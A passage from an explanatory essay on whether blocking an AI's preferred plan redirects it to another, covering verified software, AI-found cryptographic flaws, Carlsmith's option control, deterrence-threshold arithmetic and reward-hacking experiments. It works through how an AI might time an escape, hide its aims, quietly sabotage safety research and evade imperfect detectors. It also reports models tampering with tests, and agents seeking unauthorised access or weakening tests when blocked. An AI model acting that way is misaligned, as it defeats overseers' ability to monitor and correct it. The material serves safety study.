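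The reply is right that it would be far easier to prove that a machine refuses certain pathogens, but the proof would show only that the machine enforces its blocklist, not that the list is complete. A dangerous virus missing from the list would pass the check, and the proof would still be valid. Designers could instead permit only approved sequences, but the machine would then refuse much legitimate research.

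Even a good model may not last. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. A planner that knows more physics than the people defending against it would be the first to benefit.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon automate much of the work of proving things about software. It has done so sooner than many engineers expected. On 22 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the verification start-up Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work used to take years of expert effort. Anthropic's AI model,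 Claude, did it in a few weeks. According to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code.

In fuzz testing, engineers feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. This can reveal a bug but can't show that none is left. Claude turned the tests into statements about every possible input and proved them, sometimes after fixing bugs it found, and a separate proof checker called Rocq confirmed the results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 test programs built from the libraries, no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

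The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. No blocklist could name every input that might be dangerous, yet an attacker who can only choose an input will fail, however intelligent, because no input works. This is good evidence against the assumption that a rich domain always leaves a route open. Defenders in a rich domain can't check plans one by one, but they may still be able to reason about all of them together if they have an exact description of the system.

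The guarantee is also limited to those 239 ways of using the libraries, on a mathematical model of one type of processor (RISC-V) and of the Linux operating system, with a fixed amount of memory and one task running at a time. It doesn't cover larger inputs or physical faults. A program can also produce a wrong answer or reveal a password without crashing.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an experiment from April 2026 that tested the limits of such a guarantee. A programmer set an AI agent to attack a file-compression program that other AI agents had written and proved correct. The programmer removed the proofs first, in case the agent gave up on learning that the code was sound. After more than 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find one bug in a part that reads archive files, which nobody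 had verified, and another in the underlying software that runs every program written in the same language, which the proofs assumed to be correct. In terms of the network, the proved links held, but the agent found two links that were missing from the map. Because the agent was working for the defenders, engineers could then add them.

A proof may also guarantee less than its readers suppose. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes three questions about code that an AI has written and verified: whether the checker accepted the proof, whether the proof refers to the intended requirement at all, and whether that requirement captures what people want. A requirement that is true of every number, for instance, passes the first two tests but rules out nothing. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green similarly warns that a machine-checked proof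 depends heavily on how the theorem is worded. Human experts often have to check the wording, so a planner that writes proofs for its own actions would have an obvious place to look for a gap.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Verification can show that a program carries out a cipher correctly, but not that the cipher is hard to break. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, whose company sells verified cryptographic software, therefore advised engineers in February 2026 to state what they have verified, against which specification, and what they have taken on trust (*The strengths and limits of formal verification*). By the end of the year, AI had found faults in some of the mathematics that developers of such software take on trust.

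In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. But HAWK is a *post-quantum* scheme, meaning it was designed to withstand quantum computers, so moving to new mathematics doesn't guarantee safety either.

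In the second announcement, a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies said that the public faces no immediate threat and that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, are unaffected because they rest on different mathematics. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

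The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. They had consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. Without the algorithms' names, outsiders can't judge how much of the internet depends on them. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat. But in its own notice that day, the agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information.

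Cryptographers trusted these algorithms, which rested on unproved assumptions, because skilled people had studied them and failed to break them. That record was real evidence, but only about what those people could find. A route had been open all along, and a more capable searcher found it. Any safeguard trusted mainly because nobody has yet got past it has the same weakness, whether it is a cipher, a vault or a method of confining an AI. The one-time pad doesn't, because Shannon's proof covers every attacker who lacks the key. Nor do the 123 libraries, as long as the attacker stays within the conditions their proofs describe.

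The episode also supports the case for public designs. The companies told the government before announcing anything, and defenders now have a replacement ready. Willison (2026) quotes Green's remark in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is already moving to new ones. Problems that survive attack by AI will deserve more confidence than they had before. Green makes an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems on which public-key cryptography depends, which would leave nothing to move to.

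Engineers can reduce their dependence on any one assumption. Many internet connections already combine an older encryption scheme with a post-quantum one, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. This can't protect messages that someone recorded earlier under the older scheme alone, and it doesn't stop attackers from targeting the people who hold the keys. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that AIs will be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail such people, and they would rather entrust dangerous decisions to secure hardware with precisely specified rules. But that hardware would still rely partly on cryptographic signatures to recognise genuine instructions.

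## The case that redirection is worth having

Few safeguards close every route, as a one-time pad does. Most leave the planner another plan, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to find one that works nearly as well. But the other plan may take more time or resources, be less likely to work, or be easier to notice, and defenders can use each of these differences. Criminologists have measured how often blocked offenders move elsewhere, but how much worse the new choice is for them also matters.

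In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes *option control*, which shapes what an AI is able to do and what it gains by each choice, from *motivation control*, which shapes what the AI wants. Alignment researchers have long doubted that option control could work on a superintelligent AI, meaning one far better than people at almost every mental task. The best-known proposal was to "box" the AI by sealing it off from the world, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that "sooner or later, it will out".

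Carlsmith thinks this pessimism has led researchers to neglect partial limits. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith points out that societies depend on such limits. Societies make crime difficult and also teach children that it is wrong, and neither measure works completely. Someone who robbed the local chemist's might well get away with it, but the difficulty still affects whether people try.

### When an attempt stops being worthwhile

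Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She puts her chances at 50-50. If she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under a false name, and if she fails, she might go to prison. Her *outside option*, what a planner gets if it makes no harmful attempt, is to keep her job and salary. She will steal only if the gamble looks better than that.

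Suppose a planner would end up 10 points better off than its outside option if it succeeds, and 20 points worse off if it fails. A plan that succeeds with probability p is then worth 10p − 20(1 − p) points, which is positive only if p is above 2/3. The planner has four plans with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, worth 7, 4, 1 and −5 points. If defenders block the first, the planner switches to the second, which is the nearest unblocked strategy pattern. If they block the first three, its best choice is to make no attempt, even though the fourth plan, which the defenders may not know about, is still open.

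Defenders who rely on this threshold need to find only the plans good enough to tempt the planner, rather than close every route. Blocking even some of those plans helps, because it raises an attempt's chance of failure from 10 per cent to 20, and then to 30. If people notice a failed attempt, they may learn what the planner is after while they can still act.

### Improving the outside option

Defenders can also raise the threshold by making good behaviour more rewarding. If success is worth S to the planner, failure F and the outside option W, it makes an attempt only when

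p > (W − F) / (S − F).

With S = 10, F = −20 and W = 0, the threshold is 2/3. Raising W by 5 points lifts it to 25/30, or about 0.83, so the plans at 0.8 and 0.7 are no longer worth trying, even if nobody has discovered them. Raising W by more than 7 points rules out all four plans. Lowering W makes more plans worthwhile, which is why an AI with little to lose is dangerous. If it expects its developers to delete it, and counts that as 10 points worse than carrying on, the threshold falls to 1/3 and the plan with a 0.5 chance of success becomes worthwhile. Programmers slightly improve a coding agent's outside option when they let it ask for help with a task it can't do.

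The reward has to depend on good behaviour. If the AI receives an extra 5 points whatever it does, the threshold stays at 2/3. Carlsmith notes that legal rights partly meet this condition even if every AI has them, because they are worth little to an AI that has overthrown the legal order.

Harsher penalties would also work. Making failure twice as bad for the AI raises the threshold to 80 per cent. Carlsmith is wary of threatening AIs, partly because their treatment may matter morally and partly because threats between powerful agents could end in extreme destruction. He is more open to withholding a reward, as a householder might stop paying a plumber who tried to steal.

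The reward needed to dissuade an AI from seizing power depends heavily on its attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers an AI that believes it has a 50 per cent chance of seizing all the universe's resources. If the AI values every extra dollar equally, people would have to offer it more than half of those resources. The paper suggests training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. In its main example, w dollars are worth 1 − e^(−0.01w) to the AI, so unlimited wealth is worth 1 and a 50 per cent chance of it is worth 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep their promise, an offer of about $394 is enough. If it puts that chance at 49 per cent, no offer is enough, because even a promise of unlimited wealth would be worth only 0.49.

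Too much risk aversion would also redirect the AI. An extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal a nearly certain $10 than work for $394 that it might not receive.

None of this requires the AI to have feelings. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as saying that AIs only have to act as if they can make deals. Trust is a bigger obstacle. Researchers often test AIs with invented situations and false offers, and Carlsmith observes that this gives an AI reason to doubt a real offer. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that people can complete soon and verifiably, so the AI needn't rely on promises about the distant future.

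### Delay and detection

If an auditor checks one transfer in a thousand, chosen at random, a thief who moves $1 million out of a bank in five transfers of $200,000 has a 99.5 per cent chance (0.999⁵) of escaping notice. Carlsmith gives the same figure for an AI that needs five unchecked actions.

The bank then limits each transfer to $1,000. The limit is fixed, the thief can read it, and it doesn't make the theft impossible. But the thief now needs 1,000 transfers, and the chance that the auditor misses all of them is about 37 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The risk of getting caught has risen from 0.5 to 63 per cent. A thief with a threshold of 2/3 would give up.

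Detection is useful only if it comes early enough. If the thief can make all 1,000 transfers in one night, the auditor may discover the theft after the money is gone. A second limit of ten transfers a day would stretch the theft over 100 days, so an auditor who needs a week to investigate could still save much of the money.

Watching for attempts also takes less foresight than preventing them. As Carlsmith points out, an overseer only has to recognise a harmful plan while it is happening, whereas someone hardening a building or a computer network has to anticipate every plan beforehand. A fixed limit that forces the planner to act more openly therefore makes the defenders' job easier.

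### Several layers at once

Engineers often place several safeguards in a row, so that one may catch what another misses. Suppose each of four layers delays the planner by five days and has a 30 per cent chance of detecting it. If the layers work independently, an attempt takes 20 days longer and has a 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, chance of escaping detection. With only two layers, that chance would be 49 per cent, which is still below the threshold of 2/3 and so would deter a planner whose plan was otherwise certain to work.

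Suppose all four layers rely on the same list of authorised users, and the planner can add itself to the list. One plan then passes every layer with no delay and no chance of detection. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the planner finds such a flaw, the overall chance of detection falls from 76 to 68 per cent. Ten layers sharing the list would detect 97 per cent of attempts without this risk but only 87 per cent with it, and no number of such layers could raise the figure above 90 per cent.

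Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in ten billion times. If the layers always fail together, they do so one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection. To see which case is closer to reality, Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AIs safe with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three methods that fit easily into current training, including learning from human ratings, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven methods would be vulnerable if AIs drew dangerous lessons from their safety training. The comparison rests on reasoning rather than experiments, and it covers methods that shape an AI's motives, not locks or limits on what it can do. But it gives some reason not to assume that differently named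 layers fail independently.

Independence may not be enough either, because a planner chooses its plan instead of drawing one at random. The AI with 20 permitted steps had about ten trillion ten-step plans. If each of ten layers misses a tenth of those plans, independently of the others, about 1,000 plans pass them all. A planner that can search the whole set will find one, while a planner that can examine only a million plans has about a one in 10,000 chance of finding one.

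### Waiting for a better plan

A planner that knows the threshold can behave well until a plan exceeds it. The Alignment Forum entry *Treacherous Turn* credits this idea to Bostrom. Blocking the first three plans may therefore only postpone an attempt.

A planner gains from waiting only if its prospects improve. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns the same reward in every period and always faces the same risk of shutdown. It can give up a fixed amount of reward, once, to escape human control for good, and the model assumes that escape always succeeds. With a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per period, and each period's reward counting 1 per cent less than the last, escape is worthwhile if it requires giving up less than about 49 periods' reward. An AI in this position should escape immediately or never,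 since delay only adds to the risk of shutdown.

In the real world, new plans can become available. Suppose defenders have blocked the plan with a 0.9 chance of success, but the AI expects an equally good one to appear in a year. Each month, there is a 5 per cent chance that its developers replace it, which would leave it as well off as its outside option. It will survive the year with probability 0.95¹², or 54 per cent, so waiting is worth 0.54 × 7, or about 3.8 points. The plan with a 0.8 chance of success is worth 4, so the AI attempts that one now. If the defenders block it too, waiting becomes the best choice. The second block therefore reduces the AI's chance of eventual success from 80 to 49 per cent, even though the AI hasn't given up.

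*Can the AI afford to wait*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same trade-off between a rising chance of success and "goal decay", the risk that further training will change the AI's goal. An AI that could protect its goal during training would have less reason to hurry.

Replacing the AI helps only if its successor is safer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical AI in 2028 that would like to seize power. It finds several security weaknesses in its data centre but decides that exploiting them isn't worth the risk of getting caught, so it never attempts a takeover. Nobody discovers its aims. Nine months later, the company deploys a more capable AI that also has harmful aims, and this eventually leads to a takeover. The safeguards deterred the first AI, but because it held back, the company had no evidence of danger. Redwood Research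 proposes that the company offer the first AI a reward for revealing its aims and helping to make its successors safe.

### From a noticeable plan to a hidden one

The first AI in the story also does some harm by quietly spoiling research that might expose it, in areas where people find it hard to judge the quality of the work. The threshold doesn't prevent this, because it is high only when failure would have serious consequences for the planner, and a failure that nobody notices may have very minor ones.

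Suppose the planner in the earlier example also has a hidden plan. Each try succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, but a failure goes unnoticed and loses the planner 1 point in wasted effort instead of 20. The threshold for this plan is 1/11. With up to five independent tries, the planner has an 83 per cent chance of success and an expected gain of about 6.4 points. If defenders block the original plan, which had a 90 per cent chance of success and an expected gain of 7 points, the planner turns to the hidden one and its expected gain falls by less than a point. The chance of harm falls slightly, from 90 to 83 per cent, but people also lose the 10 per cent chance of seeing an attempt fail. They may be worse off, especially if a visible failure would have led them to stop building similar AIs.

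Defenders can avoid this by watching for hidden plans before they block conspicuous ones. If they noticed half the failures, and the planner lost 20 points for each one they noticed, the threshold for the hidden plan would rise to 51 per cent and the planner would have no reason to try it.

### Weak and strong planners

Carlsmith concedes that superintelligent AIs may use plans that people couldn't have thought of in advance, or couldn't recognise as harmful while they were under way. He thinks that robustly restricting a superintelligence looks "extremely challenging" without help from trustworthy superhuman AIs. If the helpers aren't trustworthy, they may side with the AI they are supposed to restrain.

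The deterrence threshold also becomes less useful as the planner gains power. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) assumes that the losses people can impose on an AI shrink relative to what it can produce. In the four-plan example, if success becomes worth 100 points instead of 10 while failure still loses 20, the threshold falls from 67 to 17 per cent. The plan with an even chance of success, which defenders could safely ignore before, is now well worth trying. A more capable AI probably also has plans that are more likely to succeed.

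Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right about an AI with many plans that are almost certain to succeed. Carlsmith accepts that such an AI can disregard the consequences of failure and avoid almost any scruple about a particular plan by choosing another. They may also be right about a weaker AI if it can fail unnoticed or safely wait until it is stronger. Carlsmith's argument is stronger when an attempt might well fail, people would notice the failure, and the AI can't count on a better chance later.

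He wants to use that period to get weaker AIs to help with safety research and to learn how to control AIs' goals before anyone builds a superintelligence. Limits on an AI's options would then have to work for only a few years, but the extra time is of little use unless the research succeeds.

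## Whether AI systems find a new exploit when an old one is patched

AI training lets researchers watch what happens when someone blocks a planner's first choice. A model sometimes scores well on a training task in a way its developers did not intend, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The developers then patch the exploit and continue training. If the happiness story describes this process accurately, the model should find a new exploit after each patch. But modern AI systems learn from examples, so they might instead learn what the patch was meant to achieve.

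### Learning what a patch is for

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong proposed giving an AI a list of specific bans and having it infer the general behaviour its owners want to prevent. In his example, the owners of a cleaning robot ban it from breaking white vases, then blue ones, then red ones. Given the whole list, the robot should conclude that it must not break any vases. It has to generalise anyway, because even the ban on white vases must hold in every room and every light. Armstrong hoped that an AI with enough examples might infer bans nobody had written, such as one on imprisoning small children. He left open whether this would work, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

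One commenter thought the problem was artificial, because a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break blue ones, and engineers who patch real systems usually know them well enough to write a fairly general patch. Armstrong replied that the vases were only an illustration. Another commenter noted that image-recognition networks cope well with pictures they have never seen, and thought that such systems might avoid loopholes because a rule with loopholes is more complicated. "Break no vases" is simpler than a rule with an exception for every colour not yet banned. Someone pointed out in reply that simplicity can also favour the wrong rule. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" is a simpler theory than any account of what those people want.

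In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker questioned the assumption that an AI will search for flaws in whatever evaluates it. They imagine a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work, while in the other he wants to work hard. Both boys behave well at first. As the first boy gets smarter, he notices mistakes in his mother's ratings and starts choosing plans that exploit them. The second boy has no reason to look for such plans, because fooling his mother wouldn't help him work hard.

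Turner and Baker agree with Yudkowsky about planners that search for the plan an evaluator rates highest. They expect a powerful planner of this kind to defeat any evaluator, even if its task is only to move a strawberry, because the more plans it compares, the more likely it is that the top-rated one got its rating through the evaluator's mistake. They conclude that designers should not build such planners, and that the difficulty comes from this design rather than from alignment itself.

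Their criticism is about how a trained AI makes decisions and leaves out the training process. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each task, a scorer rates them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This reinforces attempts that score well because of a flaw in the scorer just as it reinforces honest ones. Training can therefore find and exploit flaws even if the model never looks for any. The model and training software together are a planner, much as Lenat and Eurisko were.

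### Patches in games

Some of the best-known cases come from game-playing programs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them. In one, two teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek in an arena without edges. The hiders won every time by picking up a wall and running away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the arena and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders then learned to barricade themselves in rooms, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, which was the kind of inventiveness the researchers wanted. But both teams later found bugs in the simulated physics. Seekers rode on top of boxes, and hiders pushed the ramps out through the arena walls so the seekers couldn't use them.

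In another case a single patch was enough. A programmer trained an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for seeing new images on the screen, to encourage exploration. The agent stayed in its home town, where moving water and flowers kept producing slightly different images. The programmer raised the amount of change needed for an image to count as new, and the agent began exploring the rest of the map. The patch probably held because animated flowers change a small part of the picture while a new place changes most of it, so one threshold could separate the two.

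People remember and pass on such stories because they are surprising, so the collection can't show how often a patch holds. Measuring that requires a task in which researchers can count every exploit.

### What the detector misses

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle to study cheating. The model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target, and it submits its answer as a short program together with the test that checks it. It can pass by solving the puzzle, or by tampering with the puzzle or the test. The researchers can always compute whether the answer is right, so they know exactly how often the model cheats.

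The researchers first trained several models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger AI, which had cheated in 1.2 per cent of them without being asked to. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for passing the test. One model came to cheat on 96 per cent of puzzles. When the researchers repeated its training with a penalty for cheating, the rate fell below 20 per cent, and the share of puzzles the model solved honestly recovered and kept rising. Instructions not to alter the test also reduced cheating, but with the strict version the model stopped solving puzzles altogether. The best results came from removing the dishonest examples before any training, after which the model almost never cheated and solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles.

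The penalties relied on a perfect detector. A model can't cheat in this game without changing a file it should have left alone, so comparing the files before and after catches every case. In the earlier formula, the blocked set B contained every exploit, and the best plan outside it was to solve the puzzle.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which Turner co-wrote, used the same game with a worse detector that recognised only one of three kinds of tampering. Under a penalty, the model stopped using the detected kind completely, so a developer who trusted the detector would have thought the model honest. But it used one of the other kinds in about 26 per cent of its attempts, compared with 1.6 per cent before reinforcement learning began.

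Larger penalties made little difference, as the formula predicts for a planner that has switched to an uncovered plan.

The two experiments used different models and slightly different versions of the game, so the comparison is rough. Ward and colleagues also chose settings in which penalties would lead to undetected cheating, and did not measure how common such settings are. Still, the difference in results suggests that the penalties in *Countdown-Code* worked largely because the detector caught all the cheating.

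The simplest example of this switch in the same study came from a smaller model, which answered questions such as what colour a banana is. It earned 1 point for the right answer and an unintended bonus of 0.1 for each emphatic word ("indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite"). The detector caught all of these words except "indeed". When the researchers penalised the words it caught, the model learned to use "indeed" instead.

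Ward and colleagues then tried using the imperfect detector without blocking anything. They added two sets of extra parameters to the model and left the reward for cheating unchanged. Whenever the detector flagged an attempt, training changed only one set, and the researchers deleted that set at the end. In the arithmetic game, the model kept using the kind of cheating that the detector could catch, so it had little to gain from learning another. After the deletion, it hardly cheated in any of the three ways. The method can fail if the undetected kinds of cheating have too little in common with the detected one, and the model often learns the intended task less well than it would under penalties. Still, developers can sometimes avoid redirection by leaving the known exploit open until training is over.

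Developers may also be able to predict which exploit will come next. In the arithmetic game, the replacement was the more common of the two undetected kinds before reinforcement learning began, at 1.6 per cent against 0.8. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a more systematic test, with an AI judge as the scorer. Before training, the researchers measured how often the judge wrongly accepted each kind of exploit and how often the model already produced it. They then blocked one exploit by rule in each of four runs. Predictions based on both measurements were right about the next exploit in three runs, while predictions based on the judge's error rate alone were right in none. Four runs are few, but they suggest that the "nearest" strategy for a learning system is one that it already produces occasionally and that its judge wrongly accepts. Developers could look for such strategies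 before training starts.

Developers can also remove the opportunity for an exploit, so that they don't need to detect or penalise it. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports an early training run in which a model found leaked solutions to programming tasks. The model used them in 12 per cent of its attempts on one set of tasks, and in 43 per cent of the attempts that earned a reward. The researchers deleted the leaks and protected the test files, though the model may still find a different exploit.

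### When honest work pays

Even with a perfect detector, a successful cheat in *Countdown-Code* still earned points. An honest solution earned 1 point and a failure earned nothing. A successful cheat earned 1 point minus the penalty, which left 0.25 under the largest penalty (0.75) and 0.75 under the smallest (0.25). If a model has a probability q of solving a puzzle, an honest attempt earns q points on average, so it earns more than a successful cheat only when q is above 0.25 under the largest penalty, or above 0.75 under the smallest. This is the deterrence threshold again, with honest work as the outside option, and it may explain why larger penalties worked better here. Larger penalties made no such difference to Ward's model, which had an unpenalised way to cheat.

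Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied how much the honest option matters. They trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the checks on their own work. For roughly the first ten steps of training, the models often rewrote the checks, but their solutions still didn't pass. The models then tried to solve the problems honestly. The problems were hard and they seldom succeeded, and after about step 25 they went back to rewriting the checks, this time successfully. Both models followed this pattern in all five repetitions.

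On easier problems, one of the two models worked honestly throughout. The other, which solved fewer of them, returned to cheating. Wu and Tang also limited the number of correct solutions that could count towards each training update. The tighter the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. The first exploit in this experiment failed without being patched, but the result helps explain when a patch will prevent further cheating, because a model that can earn a good score honestly has less to gain from a second exploit.

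### Whether the lesson carries over

Armstrong hoped that an AI would learn from a ban to avoid more than the ban covers. Khalifa and colleagues found some evidence for this when they took the models trained on arithmetic and tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks. Models can cheat differently there, by copying the expected answers into their programs instead of working them out. One model cheated this way in 38 per cent of its passing solutions after arithmetic training without penalties, and in 15 per cent after training with the largest penalty. On a second set of tasks, the share fell from 14 per cent to 3 per cent.

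The model looks as if it learned caution in one setting and applied it in another, but the penalties may only have limited the spread of cheating. Before any of the training, the same model had cheated in only 3 per cent of its passing solutions on HumanEval. The arithmetic game then taught it a habit of cheating that spread to programming.

Training a model to cheat at one task can make it cheat more at less similar tasks too. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compares cheating at programming with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training a model only to cheat at programming raised its rate of sycophancy from 36 to 59 per cent, and training it only in sycophancy raised cheating at programming from 4 to 28 per cent. Detectors transferred less well. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, a detector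 trained on either sycophancy or needlessly long answers scored about 0.76 on the other, but detectors transferred to or from programming scored only 0.55 to 0.62. Measures to reduce the cheating also transferred better between sycophancy and long answers than to or from programming. A patch may therefore protect against exploits similar to the original, while the tendency to cheat still spreads to less similar tasks.

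Penalties reduced cheating on a new set of tasks in one experiment, but failed to stop a second kind of cheating within a single game in the other. The results probably differ because of what training kept rewarding. Khalifa's model was not rewarded for cheating on HumanEval, whereas Ward's model earned full marks each time it cheated in a way the detector missed. Training therefore kept reinforcing an exception to any general lesson Ward's model might have drawn from the penalty. Khalifa and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which found that penalising a model's visible reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions and go on cheating.

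### Patches that change during training

No program can check whether a short story is good or a counsellor's reply is helpful. For such tasks, developers collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, train a second AI, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the score. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one model to act as a counsellor and another to write stories, and measured the real quality of their output with separate benchmarks. In both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising, but quality rose at first and then fell. By the end, about 60 per cent of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever its assigned subject.

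The researchers responded by adding new penalties during training. Every five training steps, a language model searched 32 recent responses for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward, and proposed penalties for them. The system added at most one new penalty at a time to the active list. A second AI checked every response against that list and deducted half a point for each penalty the response triggered. The system removed penalties that responses no longer triggered. Over 200 steps, it produced 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories.

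| Average quality over the last 50 training steps | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling (scale of 1 to 6) | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing (scale of 0 to 100) | 56.0 | 60.8 |

The evolving penalties also produced a higher peak in both tasks, though the counsellor's score still fell from 3.92 at its best to 3.80 at the last step. The AI that graded these conversations also wrote the penalties, which might have biased it, but two other AI graders found gains of about the same size or larger.

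Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model. They used the responses they had collected to build about 15,000 new pairs, each with a preferred response that triggered no penalty and a rejected one that triggered at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original examples, trained a new reward model and restarted the counsellor's training. Quality again rose and then fell, while the score kept climbing. The researchers list 15 exploits from this run and describe them as mostly different from the earlier ones.

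The two lists overlap more than that description suggests. Both include "stacked multi-part questions" and, in slightly different words, the habit of repeating what the patient has just said before asking a question, so the retraining failed to remove some of the exploits it targeted. Other entries are new, and one is nearly the reverse of an old fault. Many of the first 20 penalties were for padding, but the second list includes replies as short as "Night." The next exploit can be very different from the blocked one, as it was with Eurisko's second fleet.

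The new reward model was a fixed patch once training restarted. It covered every exploit the researchers had seen in the first run, but it still failed. The counsellor did better when they combined the new reward model with evolving penalties than when they used it alone, which is good evidence that a fixed patch benefits from continual revision. The figures in the table are weaker evidence, because they compare evolving penalties with no penalties. A run that applied all 20 finished penalties from the first step and never changed them would show how much of the gain came from revising the list.

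Other work suggests that revision helps only if people revise the right thing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that repeatedly refreshing a reward model reduces reward hacking only under particular conditions. In the simulated regulations of *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), many patches changed the wording of a rule but left the exploit intact.

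An adaptive patch is also possible only after the exploit appears in the replies that the language model examines. If 60 per cent of replies share a bad habit, about 19 of the 32 in the sample will show it. If only 1 per cent do, there is a 72 per cent chance that none of the 32 will. In the meantime the exploit continues. This does little harm when the exploit is saying "Okay" too often, but it would matter a great deal in Yudkowsky's "first critical try", where nobody would be left to write another penalty after the first successful exploit.

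### What agents do when they get stuck

All these experiments changed the model through training. A deployed agent can also run into an obstacle in the middle of a task. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested this with ImpasseBench, a set of 102 programming tasks. In most runs they added an obstacle, such as a file that the agent needed to change but had no permission to edit. They tested eight models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, in a total of 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

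Only outside help could remove some of the obstacles. In nearly all of these runs, the agent had seen enough to know this after seven or eight steps. It then attempted 39 more tool calls on average, and 34.0 per cent of runs continued until the steps ran out. In 3.89 per cent, the agent made at least one unsafe request after it had the evidence, for example by seeking access it had not been given or by weakening the tests.

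In the other 96 per cent, the researchers detected no unsafe request, though their rules covered only five kinds of misconduct and may have missed others. Still, when these agents were blocked, they usually did something harmless next, such as trying again or handing in the work with a note that it was unverified. Much of this persistence wasted time and money but did not put anyone's systems at risk. The happiness story leaves out the possibility of a harmless next choice because every plan near the top of that AI's ranking involves drugging people.

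Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the task to a human, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs with an unsafe request fell from 3.89 to 0.68 per cent, or from about 166 runs to 29. The share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent. Without blocking anything, the tool gave the agent a better alternative to breaking the rules, much as easier problems did for one of Wu and Tang's models.

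The averages hide large differences between models. Without the tool, Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests in 18 per cent of these runs, three other models did so in 3 to 4 per cent, and the remaining four almost never did. With the tool, the rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash was still about 4 per cent. A low average is also only limited reassurance, because one bad run can do serious damage. In the best-known incident that Chen and colleagues cite, from July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

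The tool also led agents to hand over some tasks too early. Some obstacles in the benchmark were temporary and would clear if the agent tried again, but ten runs failed because the agent handed the task over first. Nine of these were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on tasks with temporary obstacles fell from 70 to 64 per cent. Qwen3-Coder-30B used the tool too rarely, in only a fifth of the runs where it needed help. On a separate set of tasks, the researchers added a program that tracked the model's errors and reminded it to review its remaining options. Help requests then rose from 16.3 to 42.5 per cent of blocked runs.

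## Whether it matters that the planner can see the safeguard

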